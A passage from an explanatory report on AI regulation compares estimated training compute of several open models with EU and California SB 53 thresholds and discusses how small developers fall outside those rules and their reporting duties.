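| Model | Approximate calculations | Increase needed to reach the EU threshold | Increase needed to reach California's threshold |
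|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 9 × 10²² | 108 times | 1,075 times |
| BLOOM | 4 × 10²³ | 26 times | 259 times |
| OLMo 2 (32 billion parameters) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 times | 87 times |
| Apertus (70 billion parameters) | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 times | 16 times |

None of these models is near California's threshold, so the law's protection for safety staff would not cover the people who built them either. Apertus is fairly close to the EU's threshold, and a successor twice as large could cross it. Of the organisations whose release decisions are described here, only OpenAI clearly meets both of California's tests.

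There are good reasons to exempt small developers. A volunteer group cannot afford compliance staff like OpenAI's, and most small models add little danger. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it. A small model trained specifically on dangerous biology could be more harmful than a much larger general one.

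A group below the thresholds must still obey ordinary law. California's case against OpenAI rests on laws that apply however much computing power a developer uses, and a public nuisance claim could in principle be brought against a nonprofit or an individual. But an attorney general could bring such a case only after learning of the danger, and SB 53 does not require small developers to report it.
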